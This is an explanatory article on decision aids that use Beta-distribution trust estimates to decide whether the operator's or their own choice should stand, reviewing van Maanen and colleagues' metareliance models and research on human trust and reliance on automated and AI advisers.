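# Decision aids that choose between relying on the operator and on themselves: trust models and the evidence on metareliance

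## Decision aids, operators and the choice whom to rely on

A decision aid is an automated system that gives its own answer to a task a person is also working on, such as classifying a radar contact or predicting the next event in a sequence. The operator is the person who does the task with the aid's help. When their answers differ, the operator chooses between them in most systems. Some aids can also choose, by keeping running estimates of how often the operator and the aid are each right and comparing the two. The operator and the aid may then disagree about whose answer to follow. In a metareliance decision, the aid decides whose choice should stand.

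The idea of metareliance and the term itself come from a Dutch team. *Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007) proposes designs for decision aids that choose whom to rely on, and reports a first test. *Aiding Human Reliance Decision Making Using Computational Models of Trust* (2007), by the same three researchers, formalizes the designs as two models. The aid uses the reliance model (RDMM, for "reliance decision making model") to choose whether to follow the operator's answer or its own. It uses the metareliance model (MetaRDMM) to decide whether the operator or the aid should make that choice.

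### One trial of the 2007 task

The team's laboratory task was deliberately simple. On every trial one of three buttons, numbered 1, 2 and 3, would turn out to be the correct one, and the operator and the aid both tried to predict which. Van Maanen (2010), in *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*, a dissertation that reprints both papers, walks through this example:

1. The operator predicts 3.
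2. The aid predicts 2.
3. The operator, who has now seen both predictions, relies on himself and presses 3 again.
4. The aid relies on itself and stays with 2.
5. The aid lets its own choice stand over the operator's, so the final answer is 2.
6. The correct button lights up. It is 2.

Steps 1 and 2 are predictions: each agent's own answer to the task, before anyone chooses between answers. Steps 3 and 4 are reliance decisions, in which each agent picks one of the two predictions to follow. Step 5 is the metareliance decision. (The people in the experiment only went through steps 1, 2, 3 and 6. The researchers computed steps 4 and 5 afterwards from the recorded answers.)

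It is easy to confuse "relying on the operator" with "letting the operator's choice stand", and they can come to opposite things. Keep the predictions at 3 for the operator and 2 for the aid, and there are four ways the reliance decisions can fall out:

| Operator relies on | Aid relies on | Operator's choice | Aid's choice | Left for the metareliance decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| himself | itself | 3 | 2 | 3 or 2 (the trial above) |
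| himself | the operator | 3 | 3 | nothing |
| the aid | itself | 2 | 2 | nothing |
| the aid | the operator | 2 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

In the last row, each agent defers to the other. If the aid lets the operator's choice stand, the aid's own prediction becomes the final answer. So a metareliance decision concerns how well each agent chooses whom to follow, which is a different skill from doing the task well. An operator could be a mediocre predictor and still be good at sensing when the aid is about to make a mistake.

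The table also shows that the metareliance decision makes a difference only on trials where the predictions differ and the reliance decisions differ too.

### Trust, reliability and calibration

Reliability is the true share of an agent's answers that are correct. The experimenters fixed the aid's reliability at about 70% on average and told participants that people and software both performed at around that level. In ordinary work settings, operators don't know this number and have to rely on their impression of it, which is why trust matters.

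*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. The 2007 work adopts this definition but allows the agent to be oneself. An operator has some trust in the aid and some in his own judgment, and the difference between them (relative trust) seems to account for much of his decision about which to follow.

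Van Maanen and colleagues noted that some studies measure trust with trust scales and others with scales of perceived reliability, and they chose perceived reliability because it requires no intervention by the operator. In the formal models, the aid's trust in the operator is therefore a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how often the operator is right. Unlike human trust, it involves no attitude or vulnerability. The aid holds four of these numbers, one for each agent's predictions and one for each agent's reliance decisions.

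Calibration is how closely trust matches reliability. If an aid is right 70% of the time, an operator who thinks it is right 90% of the time overtrusts it, and one who thinks it is right 50% of the time undertrusts it. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, as when an operator gives every aid roughly the same middling rating. Specificity is poor when an operator trusts the system as a whole without distinguishing its parts or functions. Specificity matters for metareliance, which depends on keeping an agent's record as a predictor separate from its record as a chooser.

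People's calibration tends to be imperfect, including in this task, so the team wanted the aid to do some of the choosing.

Over-reliance is following an agent when another is right, and under-reliance is failing to follow an agent when it is right. With only two agents, a single mistake is usually both. In the example trial, the operator under-relied on the aid and over-relied on himself with the same keypress.

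Current research applies the terms more narrowly. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI systems and found three ways of scoring reliance. Ten of the studies use only the advice and the final answer, counting acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. Another ten also use the person's initial answer, given before seeing the advice, and score only the cases in which that answer and the advice differ in correctness. The remaining two classify the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental. All three methods would mark the example trial as an error. They differ when the operator and the aid are both wrong from the start and the final answer is wrong too. The first method scores this as over-reliance, while the second leaves it unscored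 because the case doesn't show whether the person can tell good advice from bad. For the question of whom to follow, the second method seems clearly better, because the choice has consequences only when the operator and the aid differ in correctness.

All three scoring schemes assume that the person makes the final decision. The 2007 models drop that assumption, so here the terms must also apply to the aid's choices, because an aid that chooses whom to rely on can over-rely on itself.

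### Why trust is not reliance

Trust is a state that does not determine the act of reliance. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene at each link. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The Dutch team's earlier work adds the opposite case, in which an operator hands over a task through a slip in execution, without having decided to.

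Recent evidence suggests that operators' reported trust in automation can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators perform four simulated flight tasks at once. Each task had optional automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Questionnaires measured the aviators' general propensity to trust automation and, after each trial, their trust in this system. Neither measure predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, but the type of task and the mental workload predicted when they engaged it. With only 17 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use, though it probably would have detected a strong one.

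A smaller study suggests a possible reason for such gaps. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI chatbots but went to the chatbots anyway because those were available at any hour and would not judge them. Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show that a person can have sensible views about who is more reliable and still choose whom to rely on for other reasons.

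It helps to define reliance without mentioning trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines it as the probability that a decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the person's difficulty in forming accurate beliefs about the situation. Researchers can then measure losses from following the recommendation too often or too rarely separately from losses due to failing to tell cases apart.

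The 2007 aid closes the gap by always following the agent with the higher estimate, so its choices are as good as its estimates allow. The same isn't guaranteed for the operator's choices. The aid can't observe his trust directly, only what he picks and whether it was correct.

### Three designs

Van Maanen and colleagues describe three designs for supporting reliance decisions, each giving the aid more to do than the one before.

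With **feedback**, the aid reports how accurate its own and the operator's past predictions have been, and the operator still makes the choice. Agreement between the two is already a useful cue, because a shared answer is likely to be correct. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the operator needs to know how accurate each has been to judge which. The report is meant to improve the operator's calibration.

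With **reliance**, the aid decides whether to rely on the operator or on itself. The argument for going this far is that comparing two answers is an extra mental task, which the operator didn't have before the aid was introduced. The aid can recommend its choice or act on it. The operator can monitor the process and veto the choice in unacceptable situations.

In **meta-reliance** (spelled "metareliance" in the companion paper), the operator and the aid each decide whether to rely on the operator or the aid, and the aid then chooses which decision to follow. The case for this rests on the empirical premise that people sometimes choose better and machines sometimes do, so an aid that always makes the choice itself will discard some good human choices. An aid that could recognise when the human's choice was better would do better than either alone, but the premise doesn't show that an aid can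 recognise this.

The meta-reliance design also lets the aid set its own level of autonomy from trial to trial, which the team presents as an advantage. The aid acts with high autonomy when it lets its own choice stand and with less when it lets the operator's stand. This makes the design a form of adaptive automation, in which machines reallocate work between themselves and people as circumstances change. The team acknowledges that a system that misjudges when its help is needed creates problems, including unwanted interruptions, frustration and eventual disuse. To address this, they propose that the aid keep a running estimate of how well the operator chooses whom to rely on and adjust its level of support accordingly, which helps only if the estimate is sound.

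### Three conditions

Van Maanen and colleagues restrict the designs to tasks that meet three conditions.

- It must not be obvious whether the operator or the aid performs better. If one of them is plainly superior across the board, the sensible policy is to follow that one and skip the modelling.
- Both must be able to produce a complete answer, and either answer must be able to take the other's place, though the two need not be equally good or come about in a similar way.
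- Feedback must arrive, so that both can estimate how well they have been doing.

The button task meets all three conditions almost perfectly. The reliabilities are close together, both agents press one of the same three buttons, and the correct answer appears seconds later. Few real jobs are like this. The team replied that when a whole task fails the conditions, important subtasks will generally still meet them, but they gave no examples, and they list how serious the conditions are as an open question in their closing discussion. The feedback condition looks the most demanding. In the companion paper, reprinted in the dissertation, the team concedes that feedback in real settings often comes late and is not always accurate or complete. Without feedback, the aid cannot compute any of its four estimates.

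### Where the idea came from

Van Maanen and van Dongen worked at TNO Human Factors, part of a Dutch applied research organisation, and van Maanen was also in the artificial intelligence department at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Klos was at CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science. The Royal Netherlands Navy paid for part of the work, which explains why the cover story for participants was about software meant for naval ships.

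The core of metareliance was already present in a workshop paper that van Maanen and van Dongen wrote in 2005, which van Maanen reprints as the dissertation's third chapter. It speaks of allocating tasks where the later papers speak of relying on agents. There is an *object task*, the actual work, and a *meta task*, which is to decide whether the human or the machine should do the object task. An agent $i$ forms its trust in agent $j$ by comparing what it remembers of $j$'s actions with what an infallible agent would have done:

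$$T_i(j) = 1 - \frac{\text{errors by } j}{\text{number of actions}}$$

Agent $i$'s preference for handing the task to agent $j$ is its trust in $j$ minus its trust in itself, $P_i = T_i(j) - T_i(i)$. Agent $i$ prefers $j$ when $P_i$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$, prefers itself when $P_i$ falls below $-\theta_i$, and is indifferent in between.

The paper's running example, with letters for the actions, goes like this:

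| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action | a | b | c | d |
| Human | a | c | b | d |
| Machine | b | b | c | d |

The human is right in two of the four steps and the machine in three, so the human's trust in himself is ½, his trust in the machine is ¾, and $P$ is ¼. If his threshold is below ¼, he will prefer to give the machine the next step. Perfect allocation would have used the human at step 1 and the machine for the rest, making all four actions correct. In the paper's example, the human keeps the first two steps and gives the machine the last two, which yields three correct actions, the same number the machine gets alone.

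The 2005 paper points out that the same formulas apply to the meta task of deciding who should act, because an agent can do that well or badly too. An agent can have one level of trust in the human as an allocator and another in the machine, and can prefer one of them for the job. The paper calls this choice "the allocation of the allocation task". Giving the job to the machine could change who acts at each step, because the machine may remember past errors differently, weigh them differently or have a different threshold.

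The 2005 paper had no data, but it proposed an experiment using an early version of the three-button task. The experiment would cross three levels of difficulty for the human with machine reliabilities of 100%, 70% and 50%. The authors expected people to hand over the task when they trusted the machine clearly more than themselves, and to keep it when they trusted themselves clearly more. When the two levels of trust were about equal, the authors expected people to be indifferent and to make more errors in choosing whom to follow, so they thought operators would need help in those cases.

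## How well people choose between themselves and an aid

An aid might choose better than its operator simply because a program can easily store two hundred right and wrong answers, while the operator has to rely on an impression of them. In the 2007 task, the experimenters didn't let operators take notes, and the screen showed no history of correct answers.

Impressions are also open to biases that a tally avoids. Lee and See report that trust in automation tends to depend most on the automation's worst behaviour, so a few striking errors can outweigh a long run of successes. People's estimates of their own accuracy also seem to depend on how they are asked. Van Maanen cites experiments from the 1980s in which people overestimated their accuracy by 9% when they rated each answer and underestimated it by 9% when they rated a whole block of answers.

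The operator has one advantage over the aid, which receives only his answer. He knows something about how he reached that answer, so he may sense when he is guessing. The case for letting the aid choose therefore depends on how badly people choose between themselves and the aid.

### Relative trust

The idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves comes largely from research on process control. In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant manually or use three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control. A time-series model that combined these ratings with each person's standing bias for or against automation accounted for between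 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone explain less, because some of that fit comes from the individual biases.

According to Lee and See's summary of Lee and Moray's later work, operators who are confident in themselves and distrust the automation tend to choose manual control, while those with the opposite attitudes tend to choose the automatic controller. A fault lowers trust most when it occurs, but its effect carries over into later trials and gradually fades.

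Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied the same comparison in people managing faults under time pressure, in *Adaptive automation, trust, and self-confidence in fault management of time-critical tasks* (2000). Lee and See report that trust in that study dropped quickly once reliability fell below about 90%, though in other studies the drop came nearer 70% or 60%. Small faults with unpredictable results hurt trust more than large constant ones did. These findings suggest that an aid that is right 70% of the time and errs at random, like the one in the Dutch experiments, would be hard to trust.

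Relative trust describes how people choose between themselves and an aid, but it can be misplaced even when the two are identical. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that reproduced their behaviour and performed equally well.

### The pattern-learning task

In the three-button task, the correct buttons repeated the sequence 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 over 100 trials, but the experimenters altered ten of those trials at random. Someone who worked out the whole pattern could therefore be right about 90% of the time. Without the alterations, that person would have reached 100% and had no reason to consult the aid. According to van Maanen, participants didn't suspect any randomness and thought they missed because they hadn't quite found the pattern yet.

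The experimenters scripted the aid's predictions, so it did not learn anything. Its accuracy varied between 60% and 80%, and its errors came at random intervals without explanation. The experimenters chose an average accuracy of 70% because earlier research and their pilot tests suggested that people waver between relying on themselves and relying on an aid at about that level.

At the end of each trial, the correct button lit up, green if the participant's final choice was right and red if it was wrong. The aid showed its prediction whether or not the participant followed it, so he could check both that prediction and his own first one against the correct button. In a plant like Lee's, by contrast, an operator who has switched to manual control can't see how the automatic controller would have done, which may be one reason trust recovers poorly after a fault.

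### What operators believed and what they did

Van Dongen, van Maanen and Lisette de Koning gave this task to 79 college students, who each did 40 practice trials and then two blocks of 100. After each block, the students estimated how often they and the aid had been right. Forty of them made their own prediction before seeing the aid's, and 39 saw the aid's first. Reliance decisions were identifiable only for the 40 who answered first, because a student who sees the aid's prediction and then gives the same answer may have followed the aid or reached that answer independently.

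These 40 people estimated their own accuracy at 48.5% on average and the aid's at 63%. Both estimates were too low, by about 4 percentage points for themselves and 7 for the aid. They knew the aid was better and only slightly underestimated the gap, yet they followed the aid just 52% of the time when its prediction differed from theirs.

The students were also less accurate than the experimenters had planned. Both the students and the aid were meant to be right about 70% of the time, but the students' own first predictions were right only a little over half the time. If the students' errors were independent of the aid's, as the random scripting makes likely, then when the two disagreed and only one of them was right, the aid was right about twice as often as the student.

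The students followed the aid in 52% of disagreements. Van Maanen argues that this is too low, because people who consider the aid 30% more accurate than themselves (63 against 48.5) should follow it at least 30% more often than they follow themselves. This odd benchmark works out at roughly 57% of disagreements, not far above 52%, and the reported test compares 52% only with an even split. A stricter standard seems better, under which anyone who rated the aid higher and had nothing else to go on should have followed it every time. The students fell far short of that standard, though they may have had something else to go on if they could tell their good predictions from their guesses. The averages can't rule this out. But when van Maanen and colleagues later replayed recorded choices on this task, operators' final answers were still right less often than the aid's.

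With practice, the students estimated their own performance more accurately, but not the aid's. They underestimated themselves by 5 points in the first block, and by the second block this error was no longer statistically significant. Their underestimate of the aid went from 7 points to 8. The aid's errors were entirely random, but the students were more inclined to blame temporary or uncontrollable causes for their own errors than for the aid's. This harsher judgment of the aid may be one reason they continued to underestimate it.

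Since the students had the ranking right on average, miscalibration can't fully explain their choices. Van Maanen used a regression to find what predicted how often a student kept his own answer in a disagreement. The weights below are standardised, so a weight of .32 means a student one standard deviation higher on that measure relied on himself about a third of a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | Weight for relying on oneself |
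|---|---|
| Trust in oneself relative to the aid | .32 |
| Finding one's own reasoning more understandable than the aid's | .28 |
| Feeling responsible for the outcome | −.29 |

Together the three explain only 38% of the variance, and relative trust is one of several influences of about the same size. The analysis also appears to count each student's two blocks as separate observations, which would make the results look more certain than a sample of 40 people justifies.

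The understandability result makes sense, because the students could follow their own reasoning and the aid offered none. The responsibility result is more surprising, because students who felt more responsible deferred to the aid more often instead of keeping control. Van Maanen suggests that dropping a first answer takes mental effort, which people make when they care about the result. This could be right, but the students rated their responsibility after the block, so following the aid and doing well may have made them feel more responsible.

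The experiment also tested for a self bias, a tendency to stick with one's own judgment because it comes to mind more easily. Its counterpart is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine to save effort. Van Maanen expected a self bias among students who had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Overall, final answers matched the aid's about 72% of the time, whether students answered before or after seeing the advice. Among students who trusted themselves more than the aid, the match was 68% for those who answered first and 72% for those who saw the advice first, a difference just short of significance (p = .056). This is weak evidence for a self bias, and it suggests that any such bias is small.

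### People who choose well and people who overrate themselves

People can do much better than this. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. On three quarters of the 256 images, participants could see an image classifier's answer, with darker shading where it was more confident. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. All three improved people's accuracy, including the least accurate one. Participants came close to a theoretical ceiling that counts an image as correct if either the person or the classifier would have got it right.

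Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons: people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, they had to state their confidence in each answer, and they got feedback after every image. The button task also gave feedback, so feedback alone can't explain the difference. It probably matters more that people can check a classifier's suggestion by looking at the picture again, whereas the operator in the button task can't tell from a predicted "2" whether the prediction is good.

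The same feature makes it harder to attribute the result to participants' skill in choosing between themselves and the classifier. They didn't record their own answer before seeing the classifier's, so the suggestion "bear" may have helped some of them see the bear. The clearest evidence that participants chose well comes from the group with the weakest classifier. Their accuracy was higher than both the classifier's and their own without help. With the other two classifiers, participants were about as accurate as the classifier alone.

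People look more like the Dutch students on a task where they judge their own performance less well. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from an AI system that was right two thirds of the time. They switched to the AI's answer in 45% of disagreements, and 57% of their final answers were correct, so they would have done better by always following the AI. Those who overestimated their score on the first six questions switched in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among those who judged their score accurately.

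The way He and colleagues formed the groups could produce some of this difference, so the difference doesn't establish that overconfidence caused the under-reliance. They counted participants as overestimating themselves if their guessed score was higher than their actual score after advice. Ignoring advice that is usually right lowers the actual score, which makes participants more likely to be put in that group, whatever they think of their own ability.

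A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate but didn't reliably improve their choices. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among people who had overestimated themselves, which was not a significant gain, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean, since the second group, because of how it was defined, had done unusually well the first time. He and colleagues offer another explanation, that learning how well they had done left these people feeling superior to the AI.

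### Reliance on language models

With language models, people more often make the opposite error and rely on the aid too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser and answer again. In most conditions the adviser was a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently right model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, participants followed the consistently right model 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%.

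Reliance also began high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one of the four experiments, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. This high initial reliance may have been reasonable, because people who do no better than chance have good reason to take advice. The researchers chose hard questions, on which a test group had scored 47% with two options to pick from. More worryingly, without feedback, people couldn't tell a model that was always wrong from one that was always right after a few minutes of conversation.

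Part of the reason people under-rely on the button aid but over-rely on a chatbot is probably that the chatbot gives reasons for its answers. The Dutch students held on to their own answers more when they found the aid's reasoning hard to understand, and a language model can supply plausible reasoning for anything. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this and found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than a hint that only named an answer, much as the button aid did. Similarly, some of the controlled studies that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews found that explanations increase reliance without improving joint decisions, and that citations can raise trust even when they support the claim poorly.

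Relative trust still seems to guide the decision to ask for help. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could request a plan written by GPT-4. They were more likely to request one if they had more confidence in the AI and less in themselves, as Lee's pasteurisation experiments would suggest. In a second study, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received the advice, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. That confidence was not well founded, because the researchers had removed a key step from every AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

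People may also be poor judges of how much they rely on these systems. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of a set of simple tasks but used it on 47%, with no sign that it saved time or effort. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) argues that language models tend to improve what people produce while making them worse at judging their own ability. If so, regular use would distort both sides of the comparison between self-confidence and trust in the aid.

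Under-reliance persists. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites experiments in which some users rejected predictions from models that were substantially more accurate than people, even when the models gave explanations. Liking an AI's advice also doesn't guarantee following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people made the same donation decisions whether they had talked to a language model, to a person or to nobody. Because a donation has no correct answer, this result can't show whether they relied on the right adviser, but it is a reason not to assume that language models always persuade people.

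Feedback helped Jones and colleagues' participants a great deal, because they had little other information about which model to believe. It helped the Dutch students less. They saw the correct answer 200 times and worked out that the aid was better, but followed it in only about half of the cases where they disagreed with it. An aid that always acts on its estimates would avoid this mistake.

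## How the aid estimates its own reliability and the operator's

The aid computes all four of its trust estimates by counting successes and failures, giving more weight to recent ones. Bayesian statistics justifies the counting, but the extra weight on recent trials is a practical adjustment.

### Four records

Van Maanen and colleagues assume that each agent has an unknown success rate for each kind of decision. They write it $\theta^x_a$, where $a$ is the operator or the aid and $x$ is prediction or reliance. When the correct button lights up, the aid scores four answers from that trial. For the trial described earlier, in which the correct button was 2, the scores are:

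| | Prediction | Reliance decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 3, failure | 3, failure |
| Aid | 2, success | 2, success |

The metareliance decision gets no score of its own.

A reliance decision counts as a success if it led to the right answer. On trials where both predictions are right or both are wrong, the choice between them makes no difference, and both agents' reliance decisions succeed or fail together. The reliance estimates therefore mix skill at choosing with the quality of the predictions. This does little harm as long as the aid only compares the two agents, because these trials add the same score to both records.

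### From a record to an estimate

The model treats each record as a series of Bernoulli trials. These are events like coin tosses, with two possible outcomes and the same chance of success every time, whatever happened before. If that chance is $\theta$, the probability of $n$ successes in $N$ trials follows the binomial formula:

$$p(n \mid \theta) = \binom{N}{n}\,\theta^n (1-\theta)^{N-n}$$

The machine in the 2005 example was right in three of four steps. If its true success rate were 0.75, it would produce such a record 42% of the time. At a rate of 0.5 it would do so 25% of the time, and at 0.25, 5% of the time. When the record is fixed and $\theta$ varies, the formula gives the *likelihood* of each possible success rate, meaning how well that rate accounts for the record.

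Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with a *prior*, $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the record came in:

$$p(\theta \mid n) = \frac{p(n \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(n)}$$

We can leave the denominator out of the derivation because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. It only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For the prior, van Maanen and colleagues use a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with a shape that depends on two positive numbers, $r$ and $s$:

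$$\text{Beta}(\theta \mid r, s) \propto \theta^{r-1}(1-\theta)^{s-1}$$

This has the same form as the likelihood, a power of $\theta$ times a power of $1-\theta$, so multiplying the two only means adding exponents:

$$\theta^{n}(1-\theta)^{N-n} \times \theta^{r-1}(1-\theta)^{s-1} = \theta^{(r+n)-1}(1-\theta)^{(s+N-n)-1}$$

The result is another Beta distribution, with $r+n$ in place of $r$ and $s+N-n$ in place of $s$. (Statisticians call a prior with this property *conjugate*.) To update an estimate, the aid adds the new successes to $r$ and the new failures to $s$. One sentence in the paper swaps $r$ and $s$, but the formulas make clear which is which.

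The aid's trust in an agent is the mean of this distribution:

$$E(\theta) = \frac{r}{r+s}$$

The mean does not show how much evidence it is based on. It is 0.5 for both $r = s = 2$ and $r = s = 10$, but the standard deviation falls from 0.22 to 0.11. The model contains this information, but the aid does not use it, so a lead of two points counts the same after five trials as after a hundred.

### Starting values

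Trust models of this kind usually start from $r = s = 1$, which makes every success rate equally plausible and gives a mean of 0.5. Van Maanen and colleagues start from $r = 1$ and $s = 2$, which gives a mean of one third, because each phase of the task has three possible outcomes, so someone pressing buttons at random would be right a third of the time.

That reasoning suits predictions better than reliance decisions. An operator deciding whom to follow normally chooses between two predictions that are both better than random. If his own prediction is right a little over half the time and the aid's is right 70% of the time, he would succeed in about 60% of trials by tossing a coin to choose between them.

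The starting values act like three imaginary trials, one success and two failures. The 2005 formula divided errors by actions, so it had no value before the first action, and trust jumped to 0 or 1 right after it. The starting values fix both problems. Without discounting, a first success raises the estimate from 0.33 to 0.50, and a first failure lowers it to 0.25. Starting from $r = 10$ and $s = 20$ would also give one third, but the estimate would then move much more slowly. The imaginary trials matter less as real ones accumulate. An agent that is right in 70 of 101 trials gets an estimate of 0.68, rather than the 0.69 it would get without them.

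The starting values don't affect which agent the aid estimates to be more reliable. Both agents start from the same counts and get one new score per trial, so $r+s$ is always the same for both, and the one with more successes has the higher estimate.

### Origins in online markets

The method comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002), which proposed it for sites such as eBay, where strangers trade and then rate each other. The system counts a trader's good and bad ratings, adds one to each count, and uses the results as the two parameters of a Beta distribution. The mean of that distribution is the trader's reputation. Most rating schemes at the time were improvised, and Jøsang and Ismail presented their scheme's statistical foundation as its main advantage.

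Online traders have a motive to manipulate such a count. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. The count measures past behavior, so it predicts the next transaction only if the person keeps behaving the same way.

*Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) shifted the focus from honesty to ability. Its intended application is crisis management, where many parties want to help each other but don't all have good information. The simulated agents never lie, but they misperceive things, and each agent keeps Beta counts of how often the others are right. *A versatile approach to combining trust values for making binary decisions* (Klos and La Poutré, 2006) compares ways of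 using such estimates to answer a yes-or-no question. The method it favours performed fairly steadily across different settings. The 2007 papers build on this study.

The aid needs only part of Jøsang and Ismail's method. Their rules for pooling ratings from many people and for giving less weight to raters with poor reputations don't apply, because the aid observes every outcome itself. The aid also lacks an option that might have been useful, giving valuable transactions more weight than trivial ones. Every trial of the button task is worth the same, but a shipboard aid using this estimator would count a minor slip and a disastrous one equally.

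### Discounting old trials

A trader may turn dishonest, and an operator may get better or tire. To let the estimates follow such changes, the aid multiplies its old counts by a discount factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, before it adds the new score:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + \text{success}, \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + \text{failure}$$

Here "success" is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and "failure" is the reverse. With $\lambda = 1$ past trials keep their full weight, and with $\lambda = 0$ only the latest trial counts.

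Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the aid predicts correctly on the first trial and wrongly on the second:

| | $r$ | $s$ | Trust | Trust without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After a success | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.514 | 0.500 |
| After a following failure | 1.71 | 1.62 + 1 = 2.62 | 0.395 | 0.400 |

Discounting makes the order of events matter. A failure followed by a success would leave trust at 0.418 instead of 0.395, because the success is then more recent. Without discounting, both orders give 0.400.

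In the table, the starting counts shrink along with the observed successes and failures. Van Maanen and colleagues write only that the aid discounts "old evidence", which could also mean the observed successes and failures alone. Jøsang and Ismail discount only these, as do Klos and La Poutré in 2004, and the two trust values in the example would then be 0.500 and 0.388. The difference grows over a long session. If the starting counts shrink too, they soon become negligible, and trust in an aid that is right 70% of the time settles around 0.70. If they don't shrink, they keep pulling the estimate towards one third, and it settles around 0.62. The aid ranks the two agents in the same order either way, because the pull is equal for both.

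### How long a memory

The latest trial has a weight of 1, the one before it $\lambda$, the one before that $\lambda^2$, and so on. Over a long run these weights add up to

$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

so the aid has a memory of about 10 trials at $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 100 at $\lambda = 0.99$. However long it works with an operator, the total weight of its evidence never goes above that figure.

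An estimate that forgets old ratings quickly also responds quickly to changes in behavior. Jøsang and Ismail give the example of a trader who gets 25 good ratings in a row and then 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the ratings balance out, and the estimated chance that the next sale will go well ends at 0.5. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it ends at about 0.14.

Discounting older outcomes also makes the estimates more sensitive to luck. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a factor of 0.5. After five successes followed by one failure, the discounted estimate is about 0.50, while plain counting gives 0.75. The lower estimate is sensible if the failure marks a real change, but far too low if the failure was chance.

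The same trade-off applies to the button task, where the true reliability is about 52% for the operator's predictions and 70% for the aid's. If these rates stay constant and the errors are independent, then at $\lambda = 0.9$ the estimate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points for the aid and 11 for the operator. As a result, the less reliable agent will have the higher estimate on about one trial in eight. At $\lambda = 0.99$, this would happen less than 1% of the time by the end of a 101-trial session. But if either agent's reliability changed, a long-running estimate would take about 69 trials, most of a session, to reflect half of the change, compared with about 7 at $\lambda = 0.9$.

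The 2007 paper gives no value for $\lambda$. The most likely value is close to 0.99, which Klos used in the 2004 simulations, but this is only a guess. Without the actual value, nobody can recompute the aid's estimates exactly or check how much its performance depends on $\lambda$.

There is no agreed way to choose the factor either. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, $\lambda = 1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is roughly the number of observations over which behaviour stays the same. They note that the rule includes no method for estimating $m$.

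In their own analysis, they examine when discounting helps. They model an agent as a *hidden Markov model*, a system that switches at random between internal states that an observer can't see. Their main example has four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. They derive a formula for the average squared error of the discounted estimate and plot it for agents that switch states at different rates.

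- If the agent is more likely to switch than to stay where it is, forgetting is useless. By the time the estimate has caught up with one state, the agent is in another, and the best estimate is the long-run average over all states.
- If it tends to stay in a state for a while, some intermediate factor works best. A smaller one leaves too few observations to measure the current state, and a larger one blends it with earlier states.
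- If the agent never switches, any forgetting only throws away good evidence.

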